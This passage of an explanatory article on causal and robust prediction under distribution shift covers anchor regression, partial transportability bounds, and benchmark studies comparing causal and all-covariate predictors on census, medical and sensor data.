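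Anchor regression and DRIG did worse than least squares, which is a stronger result than the theory requires. One plausible reason is that reducing the weight on the disturbed gene moved some of its weight to correlated genes, which the test then disturbed. The experiment used C_ker = 1 for every outcome, and a forecaster would have to choose this value without seeing the test cells. The choice also depends on the covariates' units, because the length of β combines their coefficients.

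### Guessing the wrong interventions

Even an analyst who knows β can misjudge which interventions will occur. Christiansen and colleagues proved that the minimax predictor for a set of interventions does at least as well as the causal function under every intervention in that set. An analyst who assumes too large a set therefore loses some accuracy but still does at least as well as with the causal function.

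If the analyst underestimates how large the shift can be, anchor regression can lose its advantage over the causal coefficient. In the earlier confounded model with one covariate, anchor regression with γ = 5 has a risk of 12.2 at a shift of 10, compared with 5 for the causal coefficient. The analyst's set of possible shifts can also leave out a whole kind of intervention, such as the earlier lottery, under which no predictor beats the causal function.

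An analyst can guard against more kinds of shift by combining methods. Yang and colleagues combine their synthetic environments with DRIG, which adds protection against populations where high or low predictions become more common. But reweighting existing cases cannot produce covariate values that never occurred in the data.

If the interventions can use the confounder in an arbitrary way, no predictor may be close to the best achievable. Christiansen and colleagues show this with a model of the following form, where the noise terms have variance 1:

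H = σε_H  
X = A + ε_X + H/σ  
Y = X + ε_Y + H/σ

Since H/σ = ε_H, the training data are the same for every σ. Now let an intervention set X equal to H. At the kiosk, the owner would start setting the price by the size of the crowd, when past records show how crowds affected prices and sales but not how large the crowds were. The risk of a forecast bX becomes (1 + (1 − b)σ)² + 1.

| Coefficient | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 10 |
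|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 82 |

For each σ, some other coefficient has a risk of only 1, but only the causal coefficient's risk stays bounded across all the values of σ that fit the data. The analyst can use the causal coefficient here because A is a valid instrument and so identifies β. In the example with two covariates, the second coefficient could not be identified, so the cautious choice was zero.

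### Bounds from a causal diagram

It is hard to justify a limit on the size of a shift that nobody has seen. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) instead use knowledge of which mechanisms can change. Their method takes data from one or more source environments and a selection diagram, which is a causal graph that marks the variables whose mechanisms may change, in any way, in the new environment. All other mechanisms must stay the same. The method looks for the largest error a given classifier could have in the new environment under any causal model consistent with the data and the diagram. For variables with a finite number of values, this gives the smallest valid upper bound on the error.

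The simplest case has a binary covariate X, a binary outcome Y and a hidden confounder. Y can respond to X in only four ways: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Combining these with the two values of X gives eight types of case, so eight probabilities describe any such system. In the team's example, one source environment shares the mechanism of Y with the new environment, and the other shares the mechanism of X. These facts impose linear constraints on the probabilities, and the error is also linear in them, so standard optimisation software can find the largest possible error. A classifier that predicts the opposite of X is wrong in roughly 10% and 6% of cases in the two sources, and in at most about 18% in the new environment.

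A larger example shows why the causes are not always the safest covariates. The outcome is whether an odd number of ten causes are present, except that a hidden variable reverses the outcome in 20% of cases. A covariate W identifies the reversals almost perfectly in the sources but is noise in the new environment. Another covariate, Z, copies the outcome 90% of the time and W otherwise, and its mechanism never changes.

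| Covariates used | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

For larger systems, the team represents the unknown mechanisms with neural networks and uses gradient methods to search for the worst model. Across all environments the diagram allows, this search found a worst-case error of 90% for the first classifier and about 5% for the one using Z. Both figures appear too low. The diagram lets W become the exact opposite of the reversal, which would make the first classifier wrong every time. If the causes also became nearly constant, the error from using Z could reach almost 10%. Using Z would still be better than using the causes, but an incomplete search can underestimate a classifier's worst-case error.

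The same search can train a classifier. The algorithm finds the worst environment for the current classifier, generates data from it, retrains on all the environments generated so far, and repeats until the worst-case error stops rising. Jalaldoust and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, which the classifier had to label as below five or at least five. The digit's colour agreed with the label in 90% of cases in one source and 80% in the other, but could have any relation to it in the new environment. The worst-case error was about 95% for ordinary training, 65% for invariant risk minimization, and 25% for the new algorithm.

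The comparison is uneven because only the new algorithm received the diagram, which showed that the mechanism behind colour could change. An analyst who knew this could have removed the colour, and a classifier trained on greyscale versions of the images also had a worst-case error of 25%. The method is more useful when the diagram does not make the right covariates obvious. It can offer little if the outcome's own mechanism may be unlike that in any source.

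### When the outcome's causes change

Knowing the mechanisms sometimes helps even when no set of covariates is invariant. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, give an example with digits from 0 to 9. In the source, the outcome is the last digit of X₁ − X₂ plus noise. In the new environment, it is the last digit of X₃ − X₂ plus the same kind of noise. The outcome now has a different parent, so a regression on X₁ and X₂ fails. An analyst who knows the parents in both environments can learn noisy subtraction from the source and apply it to X₃ and X₂, without any outcomes from the new environment.

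The method can also combine several learned mechanisms. If the source contains examples of maximum, minimum and subtraction, the analyst can chain them to calculate a greatest common divisor, which no single mechanism in the source computes. An analyst who doesn't know how to combine the mechanisms can test the possible combinations on a few labelled cases from the new environment. The number of cases needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps in the chain. The main theory assumes discrete variables and no hidden confounders.

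### Choosing among several possible guarantees

Members of both teams worked together on the 2026 study by Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, cited earlier for its result on choosing between two models. The study also covers the case where an analyst knows only part of the diagram. Suppose a hospital wants to predict skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom changes with skin tone, and nobody knows whether the other does. The analyst can fit one model to the causes alone and another to the causes plus the second symptom, then use labelled patients from the new population to choose between them.

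One procedure first discards any model whose predictions are too far from those of a model trained only on the new patients. If none remain, it uses the model trained on the new patients. Otherwise it combines the remaining models, discards those too far from the combination, and repeats. This keeps the result from being much worse than the model trained only on the new patients.

Combining the candidates carefully matters when there are many of them. With 1,000 candidate models and a risk difference of 0.1 between the best and the next best, the general guarantee for picking the model with the lowest error requires on the order of 690 labelled cases. The new procedure requires on the order of 69, plus a minimum that grows with the number of covariates. These figures leave out constants, which could be large. The guarantee also covers only one new population, so the analyst would need new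 labelled cases after another shift.

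## Do predictors built on suspected causes hold up on real data?

In tests on real data, predictors that use only the suspected causes of an outcome have mostly done worse than predictors that use every available covariate, even in new environments. This doesn't refute the theorem about worst-case risk, because real data may not meet its conditions. The list of causes may be incomplete, or a hidden variable may confound them. The new environment may differ only slightly from the old ones, or the mechanism that produces the outcome may have changed. Even if the causes are right, the fitted model may be inaccurate.

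Evidence is scarce in medicine, where hospitals often use models on new populations. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) looked for methods that help clinical prediction models stay accurate on new populations. They narrowed 1,761 search results to 18 papers. They note that model developers rarely use the causal methods and call for comparisons on real data.

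### Sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared predictors of 16 yes-or-no outcomes in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained each predictor in some environments and tested it in others.

They sorted the covariates using published research and, for two hospital tasks, a medical practitioner's advice. A covariate counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The larger "arguably causal" group adds covariates that plausibly affect the outcome, or that may both affect it and be affected by it. A covariate counted as anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it. For diabetes, the causal covariates include education, sex and former smoking. Obesity and diet are arguably causal, because people may change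 their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

| Outcome | Held-out environment | All covariates | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
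| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The main comparison used about 42,000 models, including tree ensembles and neural networks. In all 16 tasks, the full set of covariates gave the highest accuracy in both the training and the held-out environments, within the margin of error. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the causal set in all 16 tasks, within the same margin. In seven tasks, models using only the causal covariates did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

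In seven tasks, the full set also lost significantly less accuracy in the new environments. The causal set lost less accuracy only when predicting deaths in hospital, where it again predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

Five tasks had anti-causal covariates, which are effects of the outcome. On their own, these covariates predicted no better than a constant guess in training, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environments. Yet adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new environments in all five tasks. This fits the earlier result that an effect of the outcome improves prediction as long as nothing disturbs it too much.

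On the eight tasks with enough training environments, invariant risk minimization and four other methods that look for invariance never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal covariates. Invariant causal prediction returned any causal parents in only one of six tasks. Another search algorithm classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though Nastl and Hardt regard it as an effect.

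To check for mistakes in how they had sorted the covariates, they removed each causal covariate in turn, then added each remaining one to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these sets beat the full set. The exception was in a task about whether a pupil answers a question correctly, where leaving out the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in new schools, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause. One possible reason is that schools teach skills at different times, so the same skill is easy in one school and hard in another.

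These checks make it unlikely that a single misplaced covariate explains the results. They do less to rule out several mistakes at once, since 500 subsets are a tiny share of the possible subsets of 54 covariates. The subsets also can't include causes that nobody measured.

### Why did the causes do worse?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that the supposed causes were often the least stable covariates. They re-examined plots from the original appendix for three tasks in which the causal set had fallen furthest behind (income, public health coverage and voting). The plots show how much each covariate's relation to the outcome changed between environments. For income, the relation changed a lot for race and place of birth, which Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, but barely changed for many non-causal covariates.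 Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or hidden variables confounded the causes.

A third possibility is that an omitted parent shifts and changes a genuine parent's relation to the outcome. The income task probably has this problem. Its four causal covariates are age, sex, race and place of birth. They exclude education, occupation and working hours, which are only arguably causal because income can affect them too. Place of birth probably affects income largely through schooling and jobs. As in the earlier example of a missing mediator, its relation to income can therefore change with the local labour market, even though it is a real cause and nothing confounds it.

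Omitted causes therefore seem the best explanation for the weak results of the strictly causal set. They explain less about the arguably causal set, which contains most of the covariates in most tasks. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the arguably causal set's loss of accuracy in the new environments was indistinguishable from that of the full set. The simplest explanation is that the remaining covariates carried extra information and the shifts were too mild to make it unreliable. Hidden causes would produce the same pattern if the remaining covariates were proxies for them, and these explanations can't be distinguished with this design.

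Machlanski and colleagues also simulated an outcome with one causal covariate and several others whose relation to the outcome could reverse sign. If the covariates are independent, the noise has variance 1, and the other covariates contribute variance V to the outcome, then least squares on all the covariates has risk 1 before the reversal and 1 + 4V after it. A predictor that uses only the causal covariate has risk 1 + V throughout, so its average risk is lower only if the reversal affects more than a quarter of cases. The simulation shows that a strong enough shift can reverse the ranking, but it doesn't show that such shifts are common. Its equation also includes the "non-causal" covariates as inputs to the outcome, so one could equally read the reversal as a change in the outcome's own mechanism.

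A loss of accuracy does not by itself show that a mechanism changed. For diabetes, every type of predictor in the main comparison was right roughly 87% of the time in training and 83% in the held-out environment. That includes always guessing the same outcome, which has an accuracy that depends only on how common that outcome is. If 13% of people have diabetes in one place and 17% in another, always guessing "no" is four percentage points less accurate in the second place.

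An average over observed environments doesn't test a worst-case guarantee, because a predictor can perform best in every observed environment and still fail in the next one. Nastl and Hardt accept this, and they question how realistic the theorem's assumptions are but not the theorem's validity. They also suggest why ordinary training does so well. If environments differ only in how common each combination of covariates is, the best classifier in one environment is the best in all of them. They argue that supporters of causal methods now have to provide real benchmarks on which those methods succeed.

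One suggested example is a 1997 model of deaths from pneumonia, which its makers hoped would identify patients who could safely stay at home. In the data, patients with asthma had a low risk of death because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which they would not have received at home. Causal reasoning should matter under such a large shift in treatment, but restricting the model to causes would not be enough. Asthma is plausibly a cause of death from pneumonia, so it would stay in the model, and the model would still fail if it left out the treatment.

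### A light tunnel with a missing influence

Experimenters can control most of the light tunnel of Kühne and colleagues, which allows a closer look at a wrong causal graph. A lamp with red, green and blue settings shines on three pairs of sensors, each with one infrared and one visible-light sensor. The outcome is whether the first infrared reading exceeds 12,500. Once the tunnel has recorded the outcome, the experimenters adjust a polariser and a small infrared lamp based on it, which affects only the third pair of sensors. In training, the third infrared reading tends to be higher when the outcome is positive, but later adjustments can reverse this relation.

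The published information about the tunnel suggests a graph in which the lamp settings account for everything the sensors have in common. Under this graph, the stable blanket (the safe set of covariates) contains only the three lamp settings. But the independence tests contradicted the graph in most of the training environments and in the pooled data. The team suspects a hidden influence, such as background light, which would add the second pair of sensors to the stable blanket.

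The team trained five predictors on 30,000 cases. For each predictor, a follower then chose the environment with the lowest average prediction from up to 24 options. The follower could noticeably lower the average only for the predictor that used all the covariates. This predictor also had the largest error when the follower had the most environments to choose from. The predictor based on the lamp settings alone was stable, but it was less accurate than one that added the second pair of sensors, even in an environment much like the training data.

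Stabilised classification, the graph-free method, selected the lamp settings and the second pair of sensors. This was the only one of the 128 possible sets of covariates that passed the method's tests of both invariance and accuracy. When the follower could choose from at least five environments, the resulting predictor had the lowest error, tied with a predictor that was based on the corrected graph and so used the same covariates.

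Mild shifts can't explain why the predictor using only the lamp settings did worse. Every environment the follower can choose reuses the same lamp settings and outcomes, so this predictor's error is the same in all of them. The remaining explanations are a hidden influence and estimation error, and the independence tests make a hidden influence seem more likely. However, a random forest learns only approximately how the three colours combine, while the second pair of sensors measures a similar combination directly, so adding their readings could improve the forecasts even without hidden light. The independence tests also rely on fitted regressions, so they are not entirely separate evidence. Repeating the experiment with the background light blocked or measured would help settle the question.

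The search also had favourable training data, because the training environments disturbed the same sensors that the follower later disturbed. Since the lamp settings never shifted, the experiment did not test how well a predictor based on causes performs when the causes shift.

### Intensive care in nine databases

Anchor regression, which penalises average errors that differ between environments, doesn't require a list of causes. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* tests it on 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. The covariates, between 100 and 200 per task, summarise patients' vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. There are four outcomes:

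- the level of lactate in the blood four hours later
- the level of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours later
- the start of circulatory failure within eight hours
- the start of acute kidney injury within 48 hours

The anchor was the database a patient came from. The team trained on five of six fairly similar databases and tested on the sixth. They also trained on all six and made predictions for the three most unusual databases: a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records, a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections, and a Chinese children's hospital.

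The team also developed anchor boosting, which replaces the linear predictor with a sum of small decision trees. Ordinary boosting fits each new tree to the errors that remain. Anchor boosting first adds γ − 1 times the average error in the patient's database to each patient's error. Suppose γ = 5, the current prediction is 0.2 too low for one patient, and predictions for that database are 0.1 too low on average. The next tree is fitted to 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 for this patient. After choosing the tree's splits, the method sets all its leaf values together to minimise the penalised error. The worst-case theorem for linear anchor regression does not cover these trees, but their predictions stay constant outside the training range, which prevents extreme forecasts.

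For creatinine, anchor boosting lowered the squared error by about 1% in four of the databases and by about 3% at the children's hospital. Linear anchor regression lowered it by 1–3% in three databases, including the children's hospital. For acute kidney injury, a measure of how well the model identifies rare events improved by about 4% at the children's hospital and 1% in some others.

These gains come from favourable values of γ, which nobody would know in advance for a new hospital. Cross-validation over the training databases typically gave values between 1 and 4. The team considers these reasonable for similar hospitals but too small for the three unusual ones.

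To gauge the gains, the team trained ordinary models on growing samples of local patients until they matched the external model. At the children's hospital, fewer than 100 patients were enough. Elsewhere, matching a small gain could take many more patients. In one database for boosting and three for the linear method, matching the best anchor model took about twice as many local patients as matching the version without the penalty.

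How best to use local data depends on how much there is:

1. With very few local patients, the external model works best unchanged.
2. With more, it is best to refit the external model. In the linear version, a penalty keeps the coefficients close to the external ones. In the tree version, the splits stay the same and the values in the leaves move part of the way towards the local data.
3. With many local patients, a model trained only on them does best, and the external data add nothing.

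The gains tended to be largest in the most unusual databases, as the theory predicts. But patients, treatment policies and recording systems all differ between databases, so the study doesn't show which difference the penalty protected against. It could be a change in confounding or in the outcome's equation, since anchor regression can protect against both.

Estimation error may also matter. When the team made the ordinary penalty on the linear coefficients ten times stronger, the best γ fell by a factor of about ten. This suggests that the effects of the two penalties partly overlap, though the team knows of no explanation. The anchor penalty also helped when the anchor was a set of diagnosis codes. Hospitals usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, which violates the assumption that nothing in the system influences the anchor. This result is encouraging for practitioners, but it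 makes the findings harder to count as evidence for the theory.

The errors also varied much more between databases than they changed with the penalty. The database with the largest error therefore did not necessarily have the largest shift, and the highest error among nine databases is a poor measure of the worst case.

### When a few local outcomes are available

In their 2026 study of domain adaptation, Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why methods based on invariance often do worse than ordinary training. The training environments usually don't reveal which set of covariates is invariant, and even the right set may predict poorly in the target environment. Both reasons are consistent with the results on the 16 tasks, where invariant causal prediction rarely returned any covariates and the causal covariates often predicted little.

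Their theory for linear models shows how much a good set of covariates could help a forecaster who has plenty of data from elsewhere but few labelled local cases. With d covariates, a regression fitted only to local data needs on the order of d/ε cases to come within ε of the lowest possible risk. If one of the candidate models from elsewhere is good enough and clearly better than the others, on the order of d local cases can suffice. For 100 covariates and ε = 0.01, that is 100 cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. They also report that results on real benchmarks support the theory.

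A predictor that uses the right causes can still perform badly if its coefficients are poorly estimated. If a covariate's variance is 25 times larger in the new environment than in the old one, any error in its fitted coefficient adds 25 times as much risk, even though the true coefficient has not changed. The theory therefore requires more data from other environments when the covariates shift further. Researchers who compare only fitted models could mistake this estimation error for a change in the causal relation.

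Small differences between models are also hard to detect with local data. By the earlier rule, choosing between two models whose risks differ by 0.01, on a scale where the outcome's variance is 1, takes on the order of 100 independent cases, plus a minimum that depends on the number of covariates. At the children's hospital, a model trained from scratch on fewer than 100 patients performed as well as the external one. The comparison is rough because each patient contributed many measurements over time, but it suggests that hospitals may often have enough data to train their own model by the time they can tell which external model is better.

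Hidden confounders can leave many candidate sets even if the analyst knows the full graph and which mechanisms changed. With d covariates there can be as many as 2^(d/4) sets, or 1,024 for 40 covariates. The number of local cases needed to choose among them grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. The theory also assumes that the model with all the covariates is always a candidate, so a forecaster who turns out to face only a mild shift can still choose it.
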